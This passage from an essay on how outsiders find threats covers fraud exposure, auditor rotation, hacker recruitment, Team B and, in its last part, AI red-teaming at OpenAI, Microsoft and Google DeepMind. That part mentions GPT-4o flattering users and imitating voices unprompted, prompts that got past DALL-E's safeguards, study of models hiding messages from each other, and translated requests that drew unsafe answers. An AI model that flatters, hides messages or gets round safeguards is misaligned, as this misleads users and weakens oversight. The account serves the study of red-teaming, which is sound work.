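More truthful reports also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, pollution from plants under the new system was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than from the others. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, whose owners had the most to fear from the regulator. But the auditors were measuring a short list of familiar pollutants, and no change to their pay would have led them to test for others.

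### Who exposes corporate fraud

The factory and Gujarat studies suggest that familiarity and close ties are a handicap. Research on corporate fraud also shows an advantage, which is that people who work closely with a company often come across evidence that outsiders would have to search for. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004, reading roughly 800 news articles for each. They call the frauds "alleged" because the companies almost always settled without admitting guilt.

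In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's own management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed it in 17 percent of these cases, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each accounted for 13 percent, auditors for about 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, for 7 percent. Employees often don't have to look for fraud to find it. At Northeast Utilities, for example, an employee came across misconduct by managers while trying to maintain safety standards.

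Dyck and colleagues estimated that access to inside information made a group 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. The advantage disappeared when they gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. Journalists' share of exposures then rose to 24 percent, probably because a big scandal justifies months of digging. Inside knowledge therefore seems to matter most for problems too small for an outsider to spend much time on.

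These shares don't measure how likely each group is to miss a fraud. A large company has thousands of employees and usually one audit firm, so employees can expose more frauds even if each employee is very unlikely to expose one. The researchers also credited whoever first made a fraud public. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee most people think of as the whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the reporter may have received the credit, which would make the employees' share too low. The shares also exclude frauds that never became public, and nobody can say who noticed those.

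Employees who know about a fraud have good reasons to keep quiet. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Money can persuade employees to speak up despite these risks. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers, and such cases are common in health care. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds there and only 14 percent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for several of them. A company that wants to hear about more threats may do better to reward employees who already know about them than to hire someone to find them.

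Auditors have inside information and a professional duty to examine the accounts, yet they exposed fewer frauds than employees did. One reason is that clients can replace them. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15 percent of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. Auditors may also see detecting fraud as outside their job. The head of one large accounting firm described an audit as using a company's own information to confirm that its statements are accurate. After a new professional standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud in October 2002, their share of exposed cases rose from 6 to 24 percent. The Enron scandal and new legislation were also putting pressure on auditors at the time, so the standard probably does not explain the whole increase.

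### When a fifth of companies lost their auditor

When Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed after the scandal, about a fifth of large US public companies had to find a new auditor. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this forced change to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. They looked only at frauds that began before the end of November 2001, when companies could not have known that extra scrutiny was coming.

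Suppose that frauds were equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. Any difference in how many came out afterward would then reflect how hard people looked. Since even intense scrutiny cannot expose more than all the frauds, the normal chance of detection has an upper limit:

normal chance of detection ≤ share of other companies with an exposed fraud / share of former Andersen clients with an exposed fraud

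In an invented example, 10 percent of the companies in each group have committed fraud. It comes to light at 3 percent of the other companies and 9 percent of Andersen's former clients. Dividing 3 by 9 gives an upper limit of one third on the share of frauds that normally come to light. The limit is slightly above the true share of 30 percent because scrutiny missed a tenth of the frauds at Andersen's former clients. The real data also gave a best estimate of about one third for this limit, so at least two thirds of frauds normally go undetected.

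The ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected, so these came to light more than three times as often at Andersen's former clients as elsewhere. For securities fraud in general it was 0.47, or about twice as often. This looks like good evidence that the new auditors helped expose fraud beyond the effect of the general increase in suspicion.

But the new auditors had also watched a scandal destroy a competitor, and had a strong reason to find old problems before someone could blame them. Journalists, investors and the companies' own staff were looking harder as well. The estimate also assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than others. Earlier accounting research found little difference between Andersen and its competitors, but if its clients had committed more fraud, scrutiny and new auditors would explain less of the gap. The clients still chose and paid the new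 auditors, so auditors hired this way can find a great deal of fraud when they are afraid enough of missing it.

### Compulsory rotation

In ordinary times, changing the auditor seems to achieve much less. After Enron, as Duflo and colleagues recount, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not do so. US rules do require a change of lead partner, the accountant in charge of the audit. The firm, its files and the client who pays stay the same, so the new partner is an outsider mainly in being less familiar with the client.

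Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied compulsory changes of audit partner from 2008 to 2014 using data from the US audit regulator. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the data covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 such changes. They found that, on average, audits did not get worse the longer a partner stayed, and they saw little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them.

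One possible explanation is that audit firms prepare for the change of partner. Gipper and colleagues found evidence of "shadowing", in which the next partner follows the audit before taking over. This should help the successor avoid beginner's mistakes, but it may also pass on the previous partner's view of where the risks lie, including some of the same blind spots.

After a compulsory change of audit partner, audit hours rose and fees fell, and both trends reversed as the new partner stayed on. Audits did not improve, as they should have if the extra hours had gone into a fresh search for errors. Much of the time may instead have gone into learning what the previous partner already knew.

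An earlier version of the study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), also covered partners who left ahead of schedule and companies that changed audit firms. These changes were more disruptive than compulsory ones and more likely to affect audit quality. They are harder to learn from, though, because a company may change auditors after a quarrel over its accounts, and the quarrel may mean something was already wrong.

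In *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, Kuang, Li and colleagues likewise found no material improvement after compulsory changes of partner. The only statistically significant evidence was that accounts audited after a change were somewhat more likely to contain a serious error that the company later had to correct. Kuang and colleagues call this evidence limited, and it covers only the errors that someone eventually found.

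These results need not contradict the ones from factories and restaurants. An inspector with a list of yes-or-no questions can probably do good work on a first visit, since a locked exit looks much the same in any building. But a false entry in a large company's accounts may stand out only to someone who knows how the business normally records its sales. Kuang and colleagues found that serious errors were especially likely after a change of partner when the audit firm had not worked for the client for long. In those cases the new partner's colleagues did not know the company well either.

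## How security agencies recruit hackers, and what the recruitment filters out

A hacker who joins a security agency may change faster than an auditor who grows closer to a client over years of visits, because the agency chooses among applicants, investigates them, trains them and forbids them to discuss much of their work. Agencies recruit hackers partly for their technical skill and partly in the hope that they will see dangers that career officials miss. This process preserves the technical skill but may filter out the ability to see those dangers.

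The first people to attack government computers on the government's behalf were mostly insiders. In 1974, two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, reported how they had broken into Multics, an operating system designed for security. They also described a new kind of attack, on the compiler, which turns the code people write into instructions a computer can run. An attacker who altered the compiler could make it add a hidden entrance to other programs, and add the same alteration to every later version of the compiler, so that nobody reading the written code would find anything wrong. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made the idea famous in a 1984 lecture and credited an Air Force report. The serving officers who described this new threat were outsiders only to the organizations that had built Multics.

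### The L0pht testimony

Many hackers of the next generation learned by entering computers without permission. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* (2022) traces how they became employable by companies and agencies. During the 1990s they published flaws openly, which shamed software makers into fixing them, and worked on their public image. Some joined audit teams that broke into systems with the owner's consent. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle*, the hackers who won legitimacy did so partly by cultivating journalists. An agency that knows hackers mainly from the news will therefore tend to meet the ones who are good at publicity.

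The best known were the seven members of L0pht Heavy Industries, a Boston group. On May 19, 1998, they testified to a Senate committee under names such as Mudge (Peiter Zatko), Kingpin and Space Rogue. The chairman asked whether the seven could make the internet unusable nationwide within 30 minutes, and Mudge replied that one of them could. CBS News reported that security experts thought such claims might be exaggerated.

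*Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998), the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' transcript of the hearing, shows that the senators already knew about many of the dangers. Their opening statements mentioned attacks on power grids, banks and air traffic control. The first witness, the computer scientist Peter Neumann, joked that they had just delivered the first 15 minutes of the testimony. In a written statement, *Computer-Related Infrastructure Risks for Federal Agencies* (1998), Neumann reminded the senators of an earlier appearance in 1996. Congress's auditors also had reports ready on weak security at the State Department and the aviation regulator. L0pht's most dramatic threat, the collapse of a whole network, was familiar too. Neumann listed three occasions since 1980 when a local fault had spread and brought down a network with no hackers involved.

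The hackers mostly added detail about attack routes and the causes of flaws. Experts had said that uncovering a Windows NT password would take thousands of years, but L0pht's program did it in days or hours. Mudge explained that someone who controlled one large internet carrier could disable a rival, so that the rival's traffic moved to where the attacker could read it. The hackers also explained that flaws persisted because software makers had no liability for them and saved money by ignoring them until somebody made them public.

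When Senator John Glenn asked the L0pht hackers whether an attacker could move GPS satellites out of position, they answered that the military had traditionally protected its satellite commands well, and that jamming the weak signal was a greater worry. Replacing an unlikely route of attack with a likely one improves a threat model even if it adds no threats to the list. It was the chairman, Fred Thompson, who asked what a foreign government could do if it hired a group like L0pht. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, considers his question prescient.

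The same review found that many of the problems described at the hearing, such as insecure power and transport systems, remained more than twenty years later. The Benton Institute's *A disaster foretold -- and ignored* summarizes an article that calls the testimony a missed opportunity. People had reported these threats to the Senate, so a shortage of outsiders does not explain why they remained.

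Mudge also said that L0pht's members, in their day jobs, had supplied much of the information for a Pentagon study of attacks that disable networks. The Pentagon classified the results at once, although most of what the hackers had supplied was public. The study may have changed the Pentagon's threat model, but its contributors could not find out.

### From DARPA to the rift with the NSA

By the time of the hearing, Mudge (Peiter Zatko) had taught a course at a NASA laboratory and was about to teach at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In 2010 he joined DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and set up Cyber Fast Track, a program that quickly awarded small contracts to hackers and small firms that would have struggled with an ordinary government bid. One contract supported Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, who used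 a laptop to interfere with the steering and brakes of two ordinary cars, a danger that academic researchers had demonstrated a few years earlier. The hackers the program funded stayed outside government and kept their own employers, projects and habits.

In July 2012 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, spoke at the hacker conference DEF CON in a T-shirt and jeans to recruit employees. The talk's abstract, preserved in InfoconDB's *Shared Values, Shared Responsibility* (2012), praised the conference's "unprecedented diversity of experiences and expertise". Alexander told the audience that they had the talent the nation needed and, according to Adore Infotech's *NSA wants to hire hackers* (2012), admitted that the agency paid less than other employers. Some attendees told SC Media that they had hoped to learn about the agency but heard a recruitment speech instead.

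The following year Edward Snowden, who had worked for the NSA through a contractor, revealed the extent of its surveillance. DEF CON's founder, Jeff Moss, asked federal employees to stay away that summer. Hecklers interrupted Alexander at Black Hat, a related conference, though MPR News' *NSA chief talks at hackers' conference in Vegas* (2013) also reports applause.

Publicity such as speeches and heckling isn't evidence that anyone's threat model changed, but the quarrel probably affected who applied for jobs. Hackers who objected to mass surveillance had the most reason to stay away, and they may also have been the most likely to see the agency's own powers as a danger.

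### Hack the Pentagon

The Pentagon ran the federal government's first bug bounty from April 18 to May 12, 2016. It paid hackers to find flaws in five of its public websites, but did not employ them. The figures in the table come from the Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016).

| | Hack the Pentagon, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Participants | 1,410 |
| Reports | 1,189 |
| Valid flaws, not counting duplicates | 138 |
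| Time until the first report | 13 minutes |
| Total cost | $150,000, about half of it paid to hackers |

About 12 percent of the reports were valid and new, at a cost of roughly $1,090 per flaw. Most participants contributed nothing. Just over 250 submitted at least one report, according to a statement by Defense Secretary Ash Carter on the Belfer Center's website.

*'Hack the Pentagon' program reveals 138 security flaws* (2016) reports that Carter said the Pentagon's usual method, hiring an outside firm to assess security, would have cost more than $1 million. That figure was an estimate, not the price of an actual search of the same sites. The comparison is also between a crowd of outsiders and a smaller group of outsiders, so it doesn't show what the Pentagon's own staff could have found for $150,000.

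The program also measured instances of known kinds of threat. The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* lists three official criteria for success: involving hackers, fixing previously unknown flaws, and spending less than other methods would. The pilot could meet all three without anyone adding a new kind of threat to a list.

The pilot's most useful result may have been a policy the Pentagon announced, under which anyone could report flaws in its systems without fear of prosecution. Hackers in the pilot had to pass background checks, according to Lemos (2016), in *Pentagon Bug Bounty Contest Uncovers at Least 100 Vulnerabilities*. An open channel can also bring in reports from people who would fail such a check or refuse to take one. A later program, Hack U.S., drew 648 reports from nearly 270 researchers in one week of July 2022.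 The organizers considered 349 of them actionable, according to The Record's *Pentagon bug bounty program turns up nearly 350 vulnerabilities*. That is 54 percent, though "actionable" may be a looser standard than the pilot's.

### What each step of recruitment removes

Hiring an employee takes several steps, and small losses at each one add up. In an invented example, 20 percent of possible applicants have an unusual way of looking for threats, so the odds that any one of them does are 1 to 4. Suppose that at each of four steps these people are 80 percent as likely to get through as everyone else:

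final odds = 1/4 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.10

With those odds, about 9 percent of the recruits have the unusual approach, less than half the original share, although no single step looks harsh. A step has this effect only if the trait it tests for is correlated with a different way of searching. Otherwise, it can exclude many people without changing the mix of approaches among those who remain.

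After Snowden's leaks, the people who never applied to security agencies probably included many critics of surveillance. In 2025, government cuts gave hackers another reason to hesitate, as CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, lost about a third of its staff.

The next filter is the security clearance, which US agencies generally reserve for citizens. Investigators look closely at applicants' foreign relatives and contacts. People who grew up in a hostile country may understand its officials better than anyone else at the agency, but they are also the most likely to have such ties. Some still get through. Richard Pipes, a Polish-born historian of Russia at Harvard, passed a polygraph test and other checks and began work on a secret CIA project in 1976, about three weeks after first hearing the details. But Pipes (1986) recalls in *Team B* that when he proposed colleagues, the CIA turned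 one down for lack of a clearance. An agency in a hurry has a strong reason to choose people who already have clearances, and most of those people have worked for the government before.

Of the rules for granting security clearances, the one about hacking may matter most for hackers. The guidelines the US government adopted in 2017 treat unauthorized entry into a computer system as a reason for concern, and the questionnaire long in use asks about such conduct in the past seven years. Officials have good reason to ask, because someone who has ignored limits on access may do so again with secrets, though they can overlook an old or minor offense. But the rule penalizes applicants for the experience that makes them attractive. Beginners can now also learn legally, through bug bounties and practice systems, and those who do may be just as good at known attacks. They may get less practice at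 noticing what nobody thought to protect, because somebody else has usually chosen the target.

Drug rules exclude people for a less relevant reason. In 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, complained that the bureau needed to hire young people, some of whom wanted to smoke marijuana on the way to the interview. At the time, the FBI rejected anyone who had used it in the previous three years, and in 2021 it cut the period to one year. A shorter ban gives the bureau more applicants to choose from, but it would bring in a different way of thinking only if marijuana users look for threats differently, and there is no obvious reason they would.

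Low pay drives away people with better offers, who are often the most experienced. Those who accept it are more likely to believe in the agency's mission and perhaps to share its view of who the enemy is. Governments have tried recruiting people part-time or for short terms instead. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, including senior figures from Meta and Palantir, part-time lieutenant colonels. In December 2025 the US government announced a Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists, who would serve for two years from 2026 at salaries closer to those in industry. Such recruits have less time to absorb an agency's habits. But four executives with similar careers may have much the same blind spots, and Palantir is a major Pentagon supplier.

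Training changes the recruits themselves. Basic training in the armed forces exists partly to make people act alike. Early in 2025 Britain announced a scheme for cyber specialists that cut basic training from ten weeks to about one month and offered starting pay of over £40,000. The scheme loosens two filters, but recruits then spend three months in a specialist course learning the forces' own methods. In the railway signalling experiment, short courses shaped which faults students found, so a shared course may well lead recruits to find the same faults. Secrecy makes this worse, because employees can no longer exchange information freely with outside hackers. The missile-defense program that built countermeasures avoided much of the problem by using different people for each mission.

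### Recruiting neurodivergent staff

Some agencies recruit autistic or dyslexic people specifically for their different ways of thinking. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has publicly encouraged dyslexic people to apply. An Israeli program that began in 2013 trains autistic volunteers, whom the army would otherwise exempt from service, to study aerial and satellite photographs. Such programs can also change the selection process, since an ordinary interview may eliminate people who avoid eye contact or take questions literally.

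The evidence of an advantage is strongest for autism and visual search, while the case for dyslexia rests more on personal accounts. In many but not all laboratory experiments, autistic people have been faster on average at tasks such as spotting one odd shape among many. That speed could help an analyst find a missile launcher they are already looking for in a photograph, but it is weak evidence about who would think of a new kind of threat. Autistic people differ greatly from one another, so an agency would learn more from testing applicants on the work than from asking for a diagnosis.

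### Team B

An agency can keep unusual opinions by recruiting people because they hold them. The CIA did so in 1976, when it let outside experts reassess Soviet nuclear strength. The results showed that outsiders can also add imaginary threats, which coverage doesn't measure because it counts only real ones. If the chatbot company's list has twelve entries, all real, and an outsider adds two real threats and eight imaginary ones, coverage rises from 60 to 70 percent, but more than a third of the entries are now false.

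The experiment grew out of a failed forecast. In 1964 the annual US intelligence estimate predicted 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but there turned out to be 1,371, according to Raymond Garthoff's CIA history, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. By 1975 a board that advised the president on intelligence believed the estimates were still too mild and asked for outsiders to examine the same data. William Colby, the CIA's director, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to three outside groups. Two studied technical questions, air defense and missile accuracy. The third, under Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

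Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) openly states that the organizers chose analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat". The members came from outside the CIA, but they were hardly outsiders to government. One had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, another was a former deputy secretary of defense, and a third was a serving general. They had at most twelve weeks to do their work.

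Team B mainly accused the official analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts supposed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack. Team B argued that the Soviets were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

A draft internal review, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), went back through the estimates since 1960 and upheld the charge. Analysts had neglected Soviet military writings that could have warned them of the missile buildup. The reviewers complained that Team B's view was "asserted, not documented", but they agreed with the outsiders that the agencies had made too little effort to understand Soviet thinking, a blind spot that affected whole kinds of threat.

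Team B's forecasts were much worse. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and they had 235. It also predicted a mobile missile-defense system that never appeared. Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong, and that its corrections on specific points always made the danger look greater. Garthoff was not a neutral judge, since he had worked on the official estimates and later helped negotiate arms control, but the bomber figures don't depend on his judgment.

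Team B also came close to the mirror-imaging it condemned when it assessed the Soviet Backfire bomber. It argued that the bomber's limited range did not rule out a role in attacks on the United States, partly because the United States planned to refuel its own FB-111 in flight and use it against the Soviet Union. CIA analysts thought the Backfire was meant for targets closer to the Soviet Union, and the Soviets did deploy it that way. Official analysts had made a similar mistake in the 1950s, when they gave too little weight to Soviet worries about Europe and Asia. They expected the Soviets to have about 700 medium-range bombers, but by 1960 the Soviets had more than twice as many.

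The most revealing passage concerns submarines. The Soviets had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without listening for them, but US intelligence had seen no such system in service. Team B found its absence hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. But failing to find a system is evidence against its existence, even if the evidence is weak. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that the system existed, and a 50 percent chance that a real one would escape notice. If nobody ever reports a system that isn't there, the chance after finding nothing is:

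(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

The chance should fall to 11 percent. Team B was right that the chance did not fall to zero, and that the official analysts sounded too sure that the Soviets would fail for another ten years. It also recommended a review by scientists with no stake in the outcome, which was better than guessing at a secret deployment.

Mistakes like this are hard to correct. A hacker can settle an argument by demonstrating the attack, but the forecast of Backfire bombers took years to disprove. Senator Gary Hart pointed out that the estimate that forecast challenged could affect tens of billions of dollars in defense spending.

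In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted the idea of outside review but concluded that the choice of B Team members had determined the result in advance. Hart, one of three senators who added separate views, considered the exercise little more than cover for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection, arguing that it made sense to ask people who disagreed with earlier estimates because the purpose was to learn why those estimates had been misleading. He added that a similar exercise in 1962 might have needed skeptics of the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. Pipes recalls that officials asked the team to make the strongest case it could if it disagreed with the estimate, and that its members argued heatedly among themselves.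 Pipes also thought that having no stake in the consensus of defense experts was an advantage.

Moynihan's argument is a good reason to let committed critics attack an estimate, but a weaker reason to rely on the estimate they write to replace it. Sincere dissent may help other people think, but it did not make Team B's forecasts accurate. The two technical panels worked better, according to the committee, with real give-and-take between outsiders and official analysts. Their narrower questions were probably easier to settle with evidence. The agencies had also sent fairly junior analysts to debate Soviet objectives with some very prominent opponents.

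The third senator, Malcolm Wallop, objected that the committee could not judge the exercise without deciding who was right about the Soviet Union. By that test, Team B explained past mistakes well but predicted Soviet forces badly.

Team B's influence remains in dispute. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. But the Senate committee rejected a newspaper's account that the official estimate had turned "around 180 degrees", and Garthoff found that Team B had little direct effect and that later changes on specific weapons came from new evidence. The best-documented change was modest. According to the CIA review, the agency's director decided that analysts should label any judgment comparing US and Soviet strength and explain its basis.

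## Who red-teams AI models, and what they are told to look for

Unlike Team B, whose members were free to question the whole official picture of the Soviet threat, people who red-team AI models usually start from a list of risks the developer has drawn up. They try to make the model produce something on that list, so most of the evidence about their work consists of counts of harmful outputs of known kinds. Only a few cases involve a kind of threat the developer had apparently not listed.

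### Experts, crowds and AI attackers

Developers' own staff do much of the testing. Microsoft's AI Red Team alone carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six public exercises in 2024 and found three types of team. Some were made up of experts in subjects such as law, health care and national security, handpicked from inside and outside the company. Others were crowds recruited through websites that pay people for small tasks or from the audience at an event. In the third type, language models carried out the attacks.

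These teams differed in how much time and access they had. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, and people at live events could complete only one. Experts had fewer time limits, and some received versions of a model without its usual safeguards. Reports on two of the exercises describe six or seven months of testing before release. Crowds concentrated on harms they could produce quickly, while experts explored other risks in more detail. Because the experts also had more time and better access, we can't tell from these cases how much of the difference came from expertise. None of the six exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and plenty of time, which would have been a better test of whether ordinary people notice kinds of threat that specialists miss.

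Professional training seems to affect how people understand red teaming. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of test prompts. Depending on their discipline, some treated red teaming as exploration and others as classification. People who explore seem more likely to find a harm that has no category yet. The interviewees also tended to overlook who would use a model and in what setting. This may be partly because people in security have long thought of threats as attackers.

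### How OpenAI uses outside testers

OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since it released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that internal teams generally set the first priorities, because they know how the company developed the model, what early tests showed and which new abilities to expect. For each area of testing, these teams ideally state what the risk is, whom it threatens, and who or what poses it. Outsiders then use their expertise and findings to make these areas more specific or add to them.

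The first priorities also influence who the outsiders are. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. A company that doesn't expect people to rely on its chatbot for legal advice has little reason to recruit a lawyer, who might be the person most likely to raise the problem. (OpenAI's own list of example areas does include law.)

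What testers are told to look for depends on the purpose of the exercise. When OpenAI wants to learn about new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. In more structured exercises, testers may be told which areas to test, which threat models to use and what format to report their findings in.

Ahmad and colleagues give several examples of what outsiders found. People testing GPT-4o's speech discovered that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI counts this as a novel risk, and it's the clearest example of outsiders adding a new kind of threat. The company then built safeguards and a test that detects departures from the approved voices. Testers of DALL-E found a group of prompts that got past the defenses against sexual images, a new route to a harm OpenAI was already trying to prevent. Others noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text,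 which led staff to study whether one model could hide a message that another could read.

After each red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's staff decide whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they must choose whether to write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave. A threat that fits no existing category can therefore still reach the company's list. But employees decide whether it does, and in the case of GPT-4o's sycophancy they gave too little weight to the testers' unease.

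The examples come from OpenAI, which had good reason to choose impressive ones. Ahmad and colleagues don't say how many of the findings staff already knew about, or what OpenAI would have achieved by spending the same money on more employees. An employee might have noticed the imitated voice after enough trial conversations.

A harmful output may also be less of a threat than it looks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for stopping as soon as a model produces harmful content and for rarely checking what a determined person could achieve with an ordinary web search. Without that comparison, a developer may list dangers that the model hardly increases, and a long list can then give a misleading impression of coverage.

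### Microsoft's outside alliance

On July 27, 2026, Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise that testing now requires. Through the alliance, Microsoft has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its red-team operations directly.

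The university gifts seem small compared with the cost of testing a large model. A group at the University of Washington received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026), and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 received that much, the total would be $450,000.

The gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories have no brief to follow. They can look for threats that Microsoft hasn't considered, but they don't have to test a Microsoft product. The announcement doesn't explain how Microsoft would add their discoveries to its threat model. The specialists in the second part will work more closely with Microsoft's staff, which should make their findings easier to use but may limit what they look for. Microsoft calls outside expertise essential in many cases, but the announcement reports no findings from either group.

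### Matching testers to the people at risk

Early red teams for language models didn't resemble the general public. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported one of the first large exercises in 2022. According to *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), most participants in that exercise and another early one were white, heterosexual and not disabled, and men often outnumbered women. Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, then tested whether it matters who does the red teaming.

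In January 2024, researchers had 225 people hold 8,360 written conversations with an unnamed AI model. A program generated each tester's instructions, which specified a rule to make the model break and could include details such as how determined the attack should be and what the imagined user wanted. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a demographic group to target. The researchers assigned half of the attacks on each group to its own members and half to other people. They expected members to be more familiar with the insults and stereotypes that real attackers would use.

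Members of the targeted group were not significantly better at making the model break the rules, but membership made more difference among the people who judged the conversations afterward. Judges who belonged to the group decided that the model had broken a rule in 45 percent of cases. For other judges, Weidinger and colleagues give 39 percent in one place and 30 percent in another, while their separate figures for the two rules suggest about 41 percent. The difference was clearest for hate speech (50 percent against 41). For stereotypes (44 percent against 41), it could easily be chance.

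The two groups of judges also seemed to object to different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Other judges more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and more often excused a conversation because the model had added a disclaimer.

A team can therefore get a harmful answer from a model and fail to recognize the harm, much as a tester may record a leaked address as a display error. If a company can recruit only a few people from an affected group, these results suggest asking them to judge answers before asking them to write attacks. But the judges applied rules from an existing policy, so the study measured how well they recognized known kinds of harm.

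Some of the most useful results came from the instructions. Because the program combined race and sex at random, the researchers found that the model was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped answers about some groups of non-white women. Tests of race and sex separately showed no significant differences. Staff given the same instructions might also have found this, since members of the targeted groups had no clear advantage as attackers.

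### What users flagged and red teamers rarely tried

Weidinger and colleagues also compared their conversations with samples from Anthropic's exercise, from a public one at DEF CON, and from real users who had flagged a system's behavior as undesirable. A program sorted nearly 15,000 conversations into 20 groups by similarity, and reviewers named each group's theme. The table shows the percentage of each sample under five of these themes, calculated from the researchers' counts.

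| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 30.1 |
| Image analysis and software | under 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7 | 1.2 | 25.5 | 2.1 |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Account passwords and security | 0.2 | 12.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

Advice was the most common theme in conversations that users flagged, but it made up less than 1 percent of the conversations in the three exercises combined. The exercises had different organizers, participants, instructions and focuses, but advice was rare in all three. False legal advice from a chatbot would probably fall under this theme.

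This could be a shared blind spot, but there are other explanations. The organizers had asked red teamers to look for harm, while users may flag harmless failures such as a poor restaurant recommendation. STAR's participants couldn't upload files, which helps explain why they had no conversations about image analysis. The program may have grouped some conversations by writing style as well as subject.

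Anthropic and DEF CON gave testers more freedom than STAR did, but the testers' conversations don't appear to have covered a wider range of topics. They clustered around themes that the organizers had not particularly asked for. The three exercises differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the instructions, but more freedom evidently doesn't guarantee broader coverage.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues for combining red teaming with field tests, in which evaluators observe ordinary use. It also recommends that, before building and releasing an AI system, developers consult the people it is likely to affect. It is a position paper and doesn't measure how many more threats developers would find this way. But the conversations that users flagged suggest that ordinary use is a good place to look for them.

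### The same harms in other languages

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested whether an English-language evaluation misses failures in other languages. Gaikwad took 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and gave them to a small Meta model from 2024, both in English and machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Another AI model judged the answers.

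The model gave no unsafe answers to the 75 requests in English, but 35 unsafe answers to the 375 requests in the other five languages combined, or 9.3 percent. The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the figures for each language are small, and no speaker of the languages checked the judgments. Poor translations or mistakes by the judging model could account for some of the gap.

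Gaikwad treats the result as a reason to involve evaluators from the places where people will use a model, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a developer's own staff could have run it. One person with a laptop and a translation program found the failures in about two hours, without help from native speakers. All 75 requests came from an existing list, so the test found known kinds of harm in new languages.

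Evaluators with local knowledge may still find things that translation misses, such as slang, euphemisms and political references. Gaikwad cites a test built from questions by 155 African experts, which showed that English-language tests overstate how safe models are in other languages. Gaikwad also cites an automated method that produced up to 195 percent more failures in long conversations in other languages than in single English exchanges. Because the conversations differed in length as well as language, language may explain only part of the increase.

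### What the instructions change

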